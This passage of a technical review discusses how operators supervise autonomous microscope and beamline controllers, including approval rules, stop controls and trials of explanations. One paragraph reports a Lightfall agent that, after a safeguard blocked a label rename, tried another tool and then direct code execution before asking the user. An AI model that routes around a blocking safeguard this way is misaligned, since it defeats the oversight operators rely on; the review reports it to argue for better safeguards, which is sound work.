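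Slautin and colleagues explain the pattern by what each acquisition function rewards. Maximum uncertainty favors unfamiliar structures, so adding varied points can help even if their values are low. Expected improvement depends on the best value found so far. Suppose that value is 1.00 and a candidate in the trap has a predicted value of 1.05 with an uncertainty of 0.05, which gives an expected improvement of 0.054. If an added point has a value of 1.30, the candidate's expected improvement drops almost to zero and the controller samples elsewhere. If the added points only reach 0.60, the best value is still 1.00, and the candidate's expected improvement stays the same unless refitting the model changes the prediction.

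The successes with high-value regions probably overstate what an operator could achieve. The group could select regions whose values were much higher or lower than the trap's because it had a complete set of stored measurements. In a live run, the operator has to guess where such regions are from the image and knowledge of the material. The 2 successes also came from only 3 runs, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent. The group counted a run as freed when its learning curve returned to the normal pattern, so the result doesn't show that the predictions became more accurate.

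Even so, the figures allow a rough estimate of when to intervene. Suppose exclusion frees two-thirds of trapped runs and saves 30 spectra each time, while the added points cost five spectra. It pays off if

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times30\,p>5,$$

which means that the chance of a trap, $p$, must be above 25 per cent. Only 20 per cent of these runs stagnated, so adding points to every run at step 20 would not be worthwhile on this estimate. It becomes worthwhile when the display shows signs of a trap. The added points also teach the model something, which lowers the threshold, but a trap that would soon have ended by itself raises it. In one published example, the undisturbed branch escaped after 40 steps.

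The operator can tell quickly whether the correction worked. In the successful examples, uncertainty jumped immediately and the measurements spread across the image and the map. After an unsuccessful guess, the learning curve looked almost the same as in the undisturbed branch. If nothing has changed within a few spectra, the operator should try a different region rather than add more points from the same one.

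### Restricting where the controller may measure

Restricting a run has a longer-lasting effect than adding a few points. With the SEEK method, experts can restrict a DKL run by limiting the candidates to certain structures in the image, or by lowering the scores where a second DKL model predicts poor spectra. Pratiush and colleagues tried both on lead titanate and measured the share of hysteresis loops that were open enough to be informative.

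| Candidates | Stored measurements | Live microscope |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 3% | 17% |
| Whole image, with scores adjusted for predicted quality | 10% | 48% |
| Out-of-plane domains only | 34% | 22% |
| Domain walls only | Not tested | 57% |

Every restriction increased the share of open loops, but by very different amounts. Limiting the search to out-of-plane domains worked best on the stored data and barely helped on the live microscope. A laboratory therefore can't assume a restriction that worked well in a replay will be the best one for its next sample. The domain-wall restriction was possible only in the live experiment, where the images were sharp enough for a neural network to find the walls.

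To restrict the candidates by structure, the expert must know before the run which structures matter. Here a simple brightness threshold was enough to separate the domains. The quality model instead needs an example of a good spectrum, which the expert can choose from the first few measurements. It also learns during the run and produces a map of where unusual spectra are likely, which someone can inspect later for new physics.

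The experts wanted open loops and restricted the search to places likely to produce them, so finding more of them mainly shows that the controller followed the restriction, not necessarily that it learned more. A researcher could not learn from this run whether in-plane domains ever behave unexpectedly, because the run excluded them. The laboratory should therefore let the random test measurements fall outside the permitted region as well. If one in ten spectra is a test, a 200-point run includes 20 measurements that could reveal that the restriction was a mistake.

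### Choosing points by hand, and the operator's own mistakes

An operator can also pick individual positions. This is sensible for answering a specific question, such as whether a dim edge gives the same signal as a bright one, but it is harder to defend as a way of running the whole search. Adachi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tuning machine-learning models by hand did worse than a random search.

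Operators can rely on the controller too much or too little. Four battery researchers tried CoExBO, the method that offers a choice of two candidates. One initially relied heavily on its suggestions, while another kept following their own preferences even as the model improved.

CoExBO limits the influence of mistaken preferences by reducing their weight over time. Let $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ be the surrogate model's prediction and uncertainty for a candidate, and let $\mu_\pi$ and $\sigma_\pi$ be the corresponding values from the model of the expert's preferences, rescaled to the same units. The preference-based candidate is chosen using the combined prediction

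$$\mu=w\,\mu_\pi+(1-w)\,\mu_f,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_\pi^2},$$

so the preferences count for less when they are uncertain. At step $t$, the software also adds $\gamma t^2\sigma_f^2$ to $\sigma_\pi^2$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The weight can therefore never exceed

$$w_{\max}=\frac{1}{1+\gamma t^2}.$$

Adachi and colleagues use this to prove what they call a no-harm guarantee. They compare how far the preference-based candidate and the ordinary one each fall short of the best possible value. The ratio of these shortfalls approaches one as the number of steps grows without limit, so bad advice does not slow the search's rate of improvement in the long run.

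The guarantee holds for every positive $\gamma$, so we can learn little from it about a run of 200 points. The table gives the largest weight the preferences can have at the published value of $\gamma$ and at a value a hundred times smaller.

| Step | $\gamma=0.01$ (published) | $\gamma=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 99% |
| 50 | 4% | 80% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 20% |

With the smaller value, mistaken preferences could still affect the last measurement, although the same theorem applies. Their influence has almost gone by step 50 with the published value, but the early measurements have already been made by then. Adachi and colleagues acknowledge that short-term performance may be worse than the ordinary optimiser's.

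The proof also assumes that the true value always lies within a set multiple of the surrogate model's estimated uncertainty around its prediction, which can fail if the DKL model is overconfident. "No harm" is relative to the ordinary optimiser, which can itself stagnate.

A simulation gives more direct evidence about short runs. Adachi and colleagues ran 100 steps on a standard test function with four settings and many local peaks, using simulated experts of varying accuracy. Even when they reversed the experts' answers, the final result stayed within the standard error of the ordinary optimiser's. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one artificial function and the faster-fading value of $\gamma$.

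Other corrections have no such safeguard. If an operator excludes the region that contains the best structure, the controller won't find it however long the run lasts. A simple remedy is to make each correction expire. A restriction might end after 30 spectra unless the operator renews it, and the display could then show what the controller would have measured without it. When the operator picks a point manually, the instrument can occasionally also measure the point the controller would have chosen. If the operator's point is better in 12 of 20 such pairs, chance could easily explain the result, whereas 15 of 20 would be fairly good evidence that the operator is choosing better points than the controller.

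### When to pause and when to stop

A pause is appropriate when the operator suspects a fault but doesn't know the cause. Steering the controller instead could make the fault harder to diagnose, because the operator would be changing the policy while the instrument or sample might also be changing. Pausing takes some time and requires a new image to correct for drift.

Stopping makes sense when further measurements would damage the sample or the tip, or when a fault has made the existing data unusable. It may also be right if the remaining budget is too small to answer the question. Otherwise, pausing keeps more options open. In either case, the instrument has to end up in a safe state. If a program stops moving an electron beam without blanking it, the beam keeps striking one spot.

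### Which actions an agent should ask about

A language-model agent can take many kinds of action, so its operator also has to decide in advance which of them need approval. Suppose answering a prompt costs half a minute, the agent's proposed action is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the operator catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. The prompt is worthwhile only if a wrong action would cost more than

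$$\frac{0.5}{0.01\times0.8}\approx 63\text{ minutes}.$$

Asking the operator is therefore worth the time before a long motor move that could crash the tip, but not before each refocusing step. The calculation assumes the operator reads every prompt carefully, which becomes less likely as the number of prompts grows.

Lightfall, the beamline control platform, follows roughly this principle. Pandolfi and colleagues require a yes-or-no answer in the chat before the agent moves a motor beyond a set distance or makes a destructive change to a measurement plan, such as aborting and resetting it. The user's login also determines which tools the agent has. The motion limits in the device controllers and the separate hardware safety systems still block unsafe commands, whoever sends them.

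The operator can instead approve a whole series of measurements at once, as in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026). An agent ran a liquid chromatograph with a mass spectrometer, which separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them by mass. It measured 28 small reaction wells to find which oxidant produced the most of an orange dye. The researcher approved the limits of the campaign once and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. The agent then chose the order of the measurements and which ones to repeat. At one point it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

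Software checked every request against the approved limits. Of 465 tool calls in the main campaign, it refused or deferred 12. In most of these, the agent repeated an identical call, tried to queue a well already in the queue, or asked for the instrument while another session was using it. In one, the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had given permission to act. After that refusal, the agent posted its request for the researcher to review.

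An agent may not always respond to a refusal so helpfully. In a Lightfall session, a safeguard blocked the agent from renaming a label on a control panel. The agent then tried to overwrite the panel through another tool, and later to run code directly. It asked the user what to do only after safeguards had blocked both attempts. The action was harmless, but the example shows why an approval rule should cover every route to the same effect. Pandolfi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a tested policy for when the agent can act unattended.

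Combining the two approaches gives a reasonable starting point for a microscope:

| Agent's action | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| Read a value, or take an image within the dose limit | Allow and log it |
| Make a small, reversible change within approved limits | Allow it and read back the result |
| Make a large motor move, apply a voltage pulse or use a high dose | Ask, unless the operator has approved that procedure for the run |
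| Change the limits, the budget or the measurement method | Ask, showing the old and new values |
| Delete data, abandon a plan or reset a device | Ask |
| Exceed a hardware safety limit | Refuse, even if the operator agrees |

### What the prompt must show

Before approving an action, the operator needs to see the command the instrument will execute, including the device's system name. A prompt such as "Move to a clean area?" describes only the intention. A prompt with only the device's everyday name would have hidden an error like the Lightfall agent's wrong match for a motor.

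For a coarse 3,000-step move of a microscope tip, a useful approval prompt would list the motor, the direction, the number of steps requested, the permitted maximum, and whether the tip has been withdrawn. It would also give the measured result of the previous move, so that the operator can spot a jammed motor before approving a longer move. It would include the agent's reason, labelled as the agent's own account, and show whether the move is reversible and which readback will confirm it.

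To approve a whole campaign, a researcher needs a broader summary. Liu and colleagues show the researcher the wells the agent may use, the objective, the maximum number of injections and the measurement method. Their software checks the method against the instrument's requirements before displaying the request, so the researcher never has to judge a method that couldn't run.

The budget on that card may affect the agent's strategy as well as the number of injections it makes. When the group replayed the stored data with tight budgets, the agent usually measured the best well at about its seventh injection. With a budget of 28, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one at injection 21. Only one replay used the larger budget, so this could be chance. Still, the objective should state whether the agent should find the best condition quickly or measure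 every condition.

Operators also need an approved way to revise a campaign after approving it. About 20 minutes after approving the real campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no control for this, so the change went directly into the campaign record without the usual approval step. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation. An "amend" button that shows the old and new limits side by side would route such changes through the approval process and record them in the log.

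If the operator doesn't answer a prompt, the harness should treat the silence as a refusal and hold the instrument in a safe state. Similarly, Lightfall rejects an outside program's request for access if the user doesn't respond after a short wait. Once the user approves, however, the program keeps its access for the whole session. That may be convenient for reading data, but it is too broad for actions that could damage a sample.

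### What happens to an action already under way

A stop button can cancel the agent's next decision without stopping the instrument. Liu and colleagues provide three controls that an operator might use in a hurry:

- Switching off the agent's permission to act takes effect before its next action that would change something.
- The Stop control cancels what the agent is currently working on. The researcher can then abandon the campaign, but an injection already running finishes, and the software records it.
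- The emergency stop also withdraws permission, refuses new submissions and prevents new results from restarting the agent until a person releases it. It, too, lets a running injection finish.

Finishing the measurement is probably right for a chromatograph, because the run takes seven minutes, the sample is already inside, and interrupting would waste the data. On a microscope, finishing could be disastrous. An operator who sees the tip heading for a step in the surface and presses a button marked "emergency stop" expects the motion to end immediately.

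The label should therefore describe the effect. A microscope could have one control for "no new actions", another for "finish this measurement, then hold", and a third for "withdraw the tip and blank the beam now". The third must work through the instrument's own control layer, so that it doesn't depend on the agent, the network or the program the agent is running. The display should also show which commands the instrument has already accepted. The chromatograph's queue holds up to 20 runs. If a stop control blocked only new submissions, a full queue would keep the instrument working for more than two hours.

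Agents can now build stop buttons as well. Lightfall's agent put an emergency stop at the top of the same control panel on which it mismatched a motor. Such a button needs testing before anyone relies on it.

Even carefully designed controls need testing. Liu and colleagues report that neither the Stop control nor the emergency stop was used during their physical campaign. A laboratory can press each control during a harmless movement on a spare sample and time how long the instrument takes to come to rest with the beam blanked or the tip withdrawn. If stopping takes two seconds and a tip can reach the surface in half a second, the operator's button cannot prevent a crash, and the instrument needs an automatic limit instead.

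## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

Reading an explanation takes time and attention, so a laboratory should want evidence that explanations improve operators' decisions. Three searches of the arXiv preprint server, for microscopes, accelerators and beamlines, found no trial comparing instrument operators' decisions with and without explanations. These narrow searches could easily have missed a journal article or a facility's internal report, so such trials may exist, but they are probably rare. The nearest evidence comes from people tuning a simulated egg cooker, and from small groups of experts and simulated users working with optimisers whose suggestions were explained. Larger studies of factory inspectors, radiologists and others involve work less like running a microscope, but they show more clearly what happens when a machine's advice is wrong.

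### What studies of instrument operators have measured

The microscopy papers mostly demonstrate a method or test the controller. The replays by Liu and colleagues involved no trial participants, and Johnson and Abshire measured their agents' success, not whether a person watching could spot a failure.

Beamline studies provide more relevant evidence because scientists were using the systems for real work. Luthra and colleagues report that setting up a basic autonomous experiment at their beamline used to take about six hours. Setting up their team of agents took 52 minutes in the first session, 35 in the second and 16 in the third. That may well be a large saving, but it compares new sessions with past practice and does not measure the effect of explanations. To learn whether the agents' messages helped the scientist catch errors, researchers would have to run similar sessions with some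 of those messages hidden.

Pandolfi and colleagues say they were more interested in how their Lightfall sessions let beamline scientists change their own control panels without waiting for a developer than in the percentage of correct results. One scientist caught the mismatched motor, but a single case is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

*Reversing the Lens* (2025) uses explainable AI to study the expertise of particle accelerator operators at SLAC, a national laboratory in California, using data from their log entries. The results could help a designer decide what to put on a display, but the study used explanations to understand the operators rather than to inform them.

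*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) studied people doing control-room work with suggestions from an AI system. Participants who reported more trust in the system reacted faster and had lower pulse rates and lower skin conductance, which commonly rises with stress. The paper interprets this as a sign that trusting participants were more relaxed. They may also have been checking the AI's suggestions less, which would produce the same pattern. These are correlations, so they don't show that raising operators' trust would make them faster or more accurate.

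### Tuning an egg cooker with and without explanations

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial of an optimiser with explanations, reported in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*. They recruited members of the public online and asked them to soft-boil simulated eggs. An optimiser recommended values for six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. One or two settings were fixed, and some of the recommended values were deliberately wrong. Participants chose values with sliders, then learned whether the egg was undercooked, overcooked or perfect. They had five attempts at each egg.

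After one practice egg, each of the 213 participants cooked three eggs with only the recommended values on the screen, then three more with the values and an explanation. The explanations came from TNTRules, the method that turns a surrogate model into ranges of settings. They listed the settings to leave alone and gave a range for each of the others. A third of the participants saw the explanations as a bar chart, a third as rules and a third as a short text.

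| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 185 of 639 (29%) | 344 of 639 (54%) |
| Average attempts needed for a perfect egg | 2.39 | 1.47 to 1.72, depending on format |
| "I was able to understand the AI recommendations" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| "I was able to understand how the egg cooking machine works" (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 3.70 |
| Trust questionnaire, total (19 to 95) | 58.6 | 61.2 |
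| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 64.8 | 58.6 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The paper also gives average per-person success rates of 32 and 59 per cent. These should match the 29 and 54 per cent in the table, because everyone cooked three eggs in each block, but the discrepancy is too small to change the result.

The most obvious weakness is the order of the blocks. Everyone cooked four eggs without explanations before receiving any. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs so that nobody could reuse an earlier answer, but participants could still have improved at using the sliders or interpreting the feedback. If practice alone had raised the success rate to 40 per cent, for instance, explanations would account for 14 of the 25 percentage points gained. Giving half of the participants the explanations first would have separated the two effects.

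The explanations also contained better advice than the baseline did. For the ostrich egg, the optimiser recommended a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8, a starting temperature of 32 °C and a yolk temperature of 63 °C. By the study's own formula, those values give a cooking time of almost nine minutes, when a perfect egg needs between 4 minutes 20 seconds and 4 minutes 45 seconds. The explanation told participants to choose a ratio from 0.6 to 0.7, a starting temperature from 32 to 34 °C and a yolk temperature from 61 to 62 °C. These ranges cover only about one three-thousandth of the combinations that the sliders allowed for those three settings:

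$$\frac{0.1}{0.6}\times\frac{2}{35}\times\frac{1}{30}\approx\frac{1}{3150}.$$

The ranges only partly revealed the answer, since their midpoints produce an undercooked egg after less than three minutes. But anyone who moved all three sliders to the top of their ranges got a perfect cooking time of about 4 minutes 32 seconds. A person could do this without understanding the optimiser, because the text told them what to change but not why. The trial is therefore good evidence that people tune better when they have accurate ranges. To test whether the explanation itself helps, both groups would need the ranges and only one group the reasons for them.

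Chakraborty and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong. In 55.7 per cent of the successful results, participants stayed entirely within the suggested ranges, and in the rest they also tried other values. But the trial could not have detected over-reliance, because every explanation was truthful and it is sensible to stay inside a range that contains the right value. Detecting it would have required some ranges that excluded the right value. At a microscope, this is the case that matters most, because a surrogate model trained on ten spectra can produce a neat range that is wrong.

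The study found no significant difference between the three formats, but this is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. With 71 people per format, a comparison of two formats could reliably detect only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more in success rate. A laboratory can reasonably let its operators choose between a chart and a rule, but it shouldn't assume that the choice never matters. The three formats also carried the same information, so the result doesn't show whether replacing one kind of explanation, such as a range, with another, such as a heat map, would affect success rates.

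### Simulated users and small groups of experts

Rodemann and colleagues tested ShapleyBO, which divides an optimiser's score among the settings, on adjusting a soft robotic suit that supports the wearer's back. The data came from 15 people who had lifted a light weight and said which of two suit settings they preferred, but the users in the test were simulated. Each was an optimiser with its own surrogate model and could replace the main optimiser's proposals with its own.

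The simulated user compared the Shapley values of the suit's two settings, one for lifting and one for lowering. It accepted a proposal if the ratio of these values was within a factor of two of the average ratio in its own search. Rodemann and colleagues compared this team of user and optimiser with the optimiser alone, the simulated user alone, a team in which the user took over every second step, and a team in which the user looked at the proposed settings instead of their Shapley values. The team with Shapley values did best on all 15 people's data, and its advantage was statistically significant for 10 of them.

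This result depended on how much the simulated user already knew, which began with 90 data points while the main optimiser began with three. When Rodemann and colleagues cut the user's prior knowledge drastically, the optimiser working alone beat every team, including the one with Shapley values. An explanation that helps a user decide when to take over is useful only if the user's own proposal is likely to be better than the optimiser's. A researcher who has studied a material for years may make better proposals, but a new user with an unfamiliar sample probably won't. The simulated user also read the Shapley values without error and applied the same rule every time, so the test shows how much the information could help an ideal reader.

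Adachi and colleagues tested CoExBO, which offers a choice of two candidates, with four battery researchers. The researchers looked for electrolytes that conduct ions well, with and without explanations. One task used a well-known combination of materials, and the other used a combination that none of them knew. In both tasks, they picked the better candidate more often with explanations, and the search reached good electrolytes in fewer trials.

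This study resembles steering an instrument more closely than the others described so far, because the participants had relevant knowledge that the surrogate model lacked. But there were only four participants, so one or two unusual ones could have produced much of the difference. The paper presents its results mainly as plots. Its acknowledgements thank only two people for taking part, so the other two participants may have been authors who knew what the explanations were meant to achieve.

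The software also gave feedback alongside its explanations. After each measurement, it estimated the probability that the researcher had made the right choice and displayed a comment such as "You probably made the right decision." People often improve when they learn how they are doing, so the feedback might explain some of the gain that Adachi and colleagues attribute to explanations. Citing earlier research, they also suggest that explaining the process and holding users accountable reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without checking. Their own evidence is one participant who relied heavily on the optimiser at first, which is too little to show that the explanations changed that behaviour.

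*Comparative Explanations* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2025) reports an even smaller study, in which five AI researchers chose between pairs of options. The problem was artificial, with five inputs and four outputs, and participants were told that only the first three outputs mattered. For each option, the explanation listed reasons to choose it and reasons to reject it. The average score was 1.69 without explanations and 1.83 with them. A simulated user who always chose correctly also scored 1.83.

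All five participants again worked without explanations first. The reported statistical test also looks doubtful. It compares three groups and gives a statistic of 18.87, but with five values in each group the statistic can't exceed 14. The test probably treated several measurements from each person as if they came from different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

A simulated user in the same study also did about as well as the ideal one just by adding up the importance scores that the explanation gave to the outputs. The human participants could therefore have done well by following the explanation mechanically. Such an explanation may be useful, but good results don't show that people understood the options or would have noticed a misleading explanation.

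### Inspectors, radiologists and advice that is sometimes wrong

Evidence from skilled people doing their own jobs is more encouraging. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024) describes two experiments, one with factory workers inspecting electronic products for defects and one with radiologists looking for lesions in chest X-rays. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict on each image, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced it. In both experiments, participants with heat maps did better.

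These participants could compare the heat map with what they knew. A factory worker who sees a highlighted solder joint can check whether it is defective. If the heat map highlights an intact area instead, the worker has a reason to reject the verdict. A microscope operator can make a similar check when the heat map highlights a streak left by the scan. An ordinary particle edge is much harder to judge, because whether to take a spectrum there depends on a property that isn't visible in the image.

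Highlights in the wrong place can also do harm. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, which Senoner and colleagues cite, describes experiments that imitated quality control in a chocolate factory. Highlighting made people faster, and it helped them when it marked the fault. When it marked an intact area and the fault was elsewhere, people searched the rest of the image less and made more mistakes. An operator whose display highlights one region could similarly miss a drifting image or a damaged area.

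Bansal and colleagues studied over-reliance in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could in principle correct the other. People did better with the AI's help than without it, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

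Trials of agent-transparency displays have had better results. In a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, participants directing unmanned vehicles chose between two plans from an agent whose preferred plan was not always the better one. They chose better when the display included the agent's reasoning, and better still when it added predictions and uncertainty, without reporting a heavier workload. An instrument operator faces a similar choice between a proposed measurement and the best alternative. But more information doesn't always help, as the trial with the supply-carrying robot showed.

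### Trust, understanding, speed and catching errors

A single success rate can hide an increase in over-reliance. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people monitoring drones for cyberattacks, therefore records each participant's decision before and after they use the explanations. It uses two measures of appropriate reliance:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
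- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Suppose an operator is wrong in 50 cases where the controller is right, and right in 20 cases where the controller is wrong. Without explanations, the operator switches to the controller's answer in 30 of the 50 cases and keeps the right decision in 16 of the 20, for 46 correct decisions. With explanations, the operator switches in 40 of the 50 and keeps the right decision in 10 of the 20, for 50 correct decisions. The total is higher with explanations, but the operator accepts half of the wrong advice instead of a fifth.

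Trust is easier to measure, but it doesn't reveal this kind of change. In the egg study, the trust score rose by 2.6 points, about a quarter of the typical spread between participants. That rise might have been appropriate, because the advice on the screen had improved. But the score would probably have risen even if the ranges had been subtly wrong, as long as participants hadn't noticed.

Correcting a system can also change how good it seems. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had participants review a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in images. Those who adjusted the boxes thought the system was less accurate, and trusted it less, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Telling participants that the system was learning from their corrections made no significant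 difference. All groups thought the system's accuracy was falling, although it stayed the same.

In two further experiments, participants instead adjusted a list of the words most relevant to a text's topic, a choice that is partly a matter of opinion. Adjusting the list did not affect their trust or how accurate they thought the system was. They believed it was improving over time, although its accuracy again stayed constant. If the same happens at a microscope, an operator who spends a session correcting peak fits may come to distrust a good controller, while one who votes on which spectra look interesting may think the controller is improving when it isn't. The prediction error on spectra kept out of the fitting is a better measure of the controller's accuracy than the operator's impression.

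Understanding is also hard to measure by asking people about it. In the egg study, answers to two direct questions showed clear gains, but scores on the part of the trust questionnaire that covers understanding and predictability did not change significantly, staying at about 3.3 out of 5. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have felt they understood more because they were succeeding. Asking them to predict the optimiser's next recommendation would have tested their understanding more directly.

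The egg study measured speed by the number of attempts, which fell by about 0.8 per successful egg, and did not record how long people took. On an instrument, the time saved depends on how long each attempt lasts. If a tuning trial takes three minutes, saving 0.8 of a trial would save nearly two and a half minutes, which is plenty of time to read an explanation, but if a point takes five seconds, it would save only four seconds, less than the time needed to read one.

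### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because studies make different comparisons. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of many experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no significant difference to this. Senoner and colleagues instead asked whether people using an AI do better with a heat map than without one. Suppose people alone get 70 per cent of decisions right and the AI alone gets 90. If people using the AI get 80 per cent without explanations and 85 with them, the explanations help, but the team is still worse than the AI alone.

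This is a further argument against having the operator choose individual points in a fast spectroscopy run, if the controller chooses them better. It doesn't show that the controller should run unsupervised, because the experiments compared people and machines on the same task with a known right answer, whereas an operator also has to decide whether the target is worth pursuing and whether the sample has moved.

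The accuracy of the advice can change the apparent effect of an explanation even when people respond in the same way. Suppose an explanation makes operators 10 percentage points more likely to accept any proposal, good or bad. If $p$ is the share of proposals that are good, $G$ the gain from accepting a good one and $L$ the loss from accepting a bad one, the average effect per proposal is

$$0.1\,\bigl[p\,G-(1-p)\,L\bigr].$$

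The effect is positive only if $p$ is greater than $L/(L+G)$. When the gain and the loss are equal, the explanation helps if more than half of the proposals are good. If a bad proposal loses nine times as much as a good one gains, more than 90 per cent of them have to be good. A study of a very accurate system could therefore find that explanations improve performance, while a study of a less accurate one finds over-reliance. The egg study is an extreme case, because its explanations were always truthful. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier studies had found benefits only where the AI alone was better than both the person and the team.

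The benefit also depends on what the person knows. Vaccaro and colleagues found that working with an AI tended to improve results when people alone were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The ShapleyBO simulation showed the same pattern when its users lost their prior knowledge. Who does better can also change during a task. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (Savage and del Rio Chanona, 2024) describes earlier work by Kanarik and colleagues on a process for making computer chips. Experts sped up the search at the beginning, but later the optimiser did better alone, possibly because experts tend to change only one or two settings at a time. On a microscope, an expert's knowledge may likewise be most useful before the run and during its first 20 or so spectra, when the surrogate model has the least data.

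Savage and del Rio Chanona's method offers the expert several promising, deliberately varied candidates, with a predicted result for each. In their tests, even a user with no relevant knowledge did about as well as the standard optimiser. An operator choosing among good options can't do much damage, so this kind of display depends less on the operator judging an explanation correctly. But if the surrogate model has learned the wrong thing, every option may be poor.

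People also have to be able and willing to check an explanation. Chakraborty and colleagues cite research in which the benefit of explanations depended on how hard the task was and how much effort the explanation took to process. They also cite a suggestion that example-based explanations may encourage over-reliance more than feature-based ones. An operator shown the measured patches most similar to the chosen one might therefore accept the point because the patches look convincing, without looking at the spectra beside them.

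One way to encourage checking is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca and colleagues found in *To trust or to think* (2021) that such measures, which they call cognitive forcing functions, can reduce over-reliance, although participants liked them less than ordinary explanations. When a run pauses, the software could show the raw spectra and the image first, ask the operator whether to continue, change something or stop, and only then reveal the controller's proposal and its reasons. If this took 20 seconds at each of four pauses, it would add 80 seconds to the 17-minute nanoparticle run.

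## Testing a display with the people who will use it

A facility can test a display on its own operators by having them supervise recorded or simulated runs, some with deliberately inserted faults. The organisers know which runs are faulty, so they can score every decision. The tests also leave the instrument free. Guinan and colleagues point out that repeated testing on a physical microscope is slow and keeps other people from using it.

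### Building the test runs

Liu and colleagues made a replay for the agent that ran their chromatograph by replacing the instrument with software that returned the recorded file for whichever well the agent chose. They kept the agent, its tools and its checks the same. A microscopy facility can do this with a full grid of stored spectra, so that the replay can follow the operator's corrections. If the facility has only the log of an ordinary run, the test has to end when the operator makes a decision.

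A display can also be tested on a simulator. *Mic-hackathon 2024* (Pratiush, Houston and colleagues, 2025) describes DTMicroscope, a simulated microscope that accepts the same scripting commands as the real one. Simulators that model the instrument's physics are better for imitating hardware faults. *A versatile generalized digital twin for Electron Microscopy* (Pfeifer, Lupini and Hoglund, 2026) presents one that models the path of the beam through the lenses. *From Closed-Loop Optimization to Open Decision Making* (Liu, Slautin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of a probe microscope's scanner that reproduces typical traces to within a few nanometres. Most of the remaining mismatch came from noise, which an experienced operator might notice.

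The organisers should try to break the simulator before they collect any data. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of business software agents, describes a simulated database that ignored misspelled field names and returned every record, while the agent treated the results as filtered. This and similar errors forced the researchers to discard 51 pilot runs. A microscope replay could fail similarly by returning the nearest stored spectrum when the controller requests a position outside the grid.

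The inserted faults should cover the causes described earlier, such as a bad scalarizer, an overconfident model and a drifting sample. Some runs should also contain a real discovery, so that operators can't score well by rejecting everything odd. Faults recorded in past runs are the most realistic, but a facility may have too few of them.

Airports have long used inserted faults to test security officers. Their software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the officer notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these events from one airport. Officers who caught more inserted images also did better when people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them, so inserted faults can measure a skill that matters in real work.

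However, an insertion is easier to catch if it looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 officers and estimated that their miss rate for badly aligned threats would have been 6.5 percentage points higher if those threats had lined up naturally with the other items. On a microscope, a simulated drift might leave a telltale blank strip along one edge of the image. Before the trial, an experienced operator who won't take part should try to tell the inserted faults from real ones.

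People also miss more targets when targets are rare. The airport inserted threats into 2.9 per cent of images, and at that rate an operator would have to watch about 276 runs to see eight faults. A facility will probably need to put faults in about half of its test runs, so its operators will be more alert than usual. The difference between two displays' detection rates is therefore a better guide to real work than either rate alone.

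### Testing the explanation before people see it

Testing an explanation on people is pointless if the explanation misdescribes the controller. The test described for heat maps, which refits the model to shuffled measurements, works just as well for a list of ranges or a written summary. The organisers can also switch the acquisition function to maximum uncertainty. The explanation is wrong if it still describes a search for a strong signal.

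A good explanation should also help someone predict the controller's next choice. The organisers could take 50 steps from different runs and, for each one, show a colleague the image, the measurements so far and the explanations of the last few choices. The colleague then picks the next point from five well-separated candidates. Someone guessing would get about 10 right on average, and would get 17 or more right less than 2 per cent of the time. Another colleague should do the same test without the explanations, because the earlier positions alone can be enough to predict the next one, especially in a trapped run.

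The organisers can also use a full grid to check explanations against real measurements. Chakraborty and colleagues ran a similar check on TNTRules, using five mathematical functions whose true values they knew. Between 98 and 100 per cent of those values fell inside the stated intervals.

An explanation can pass all these tests and still mislead people. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, studied written explanations of a model that forecasts a household's electricity use. They gave the model false figures for past consumption, which made its forecasts unreliable, and the explanations accurately described how the model had used those figures. The two language models that had written the explanations then judged the forecasts. With the input data and Shapley values, they flagged 30 per cent of the unreliable forecasts, but only 15 per cent when they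 also had the written explanation. The explanations did no harm on normal inputs, so a trial without faults would have missed the problem. The result may not hold for people, but a facility can copy the study's design.

### Choosing the displays to compare

A complete trial would compare four displays:

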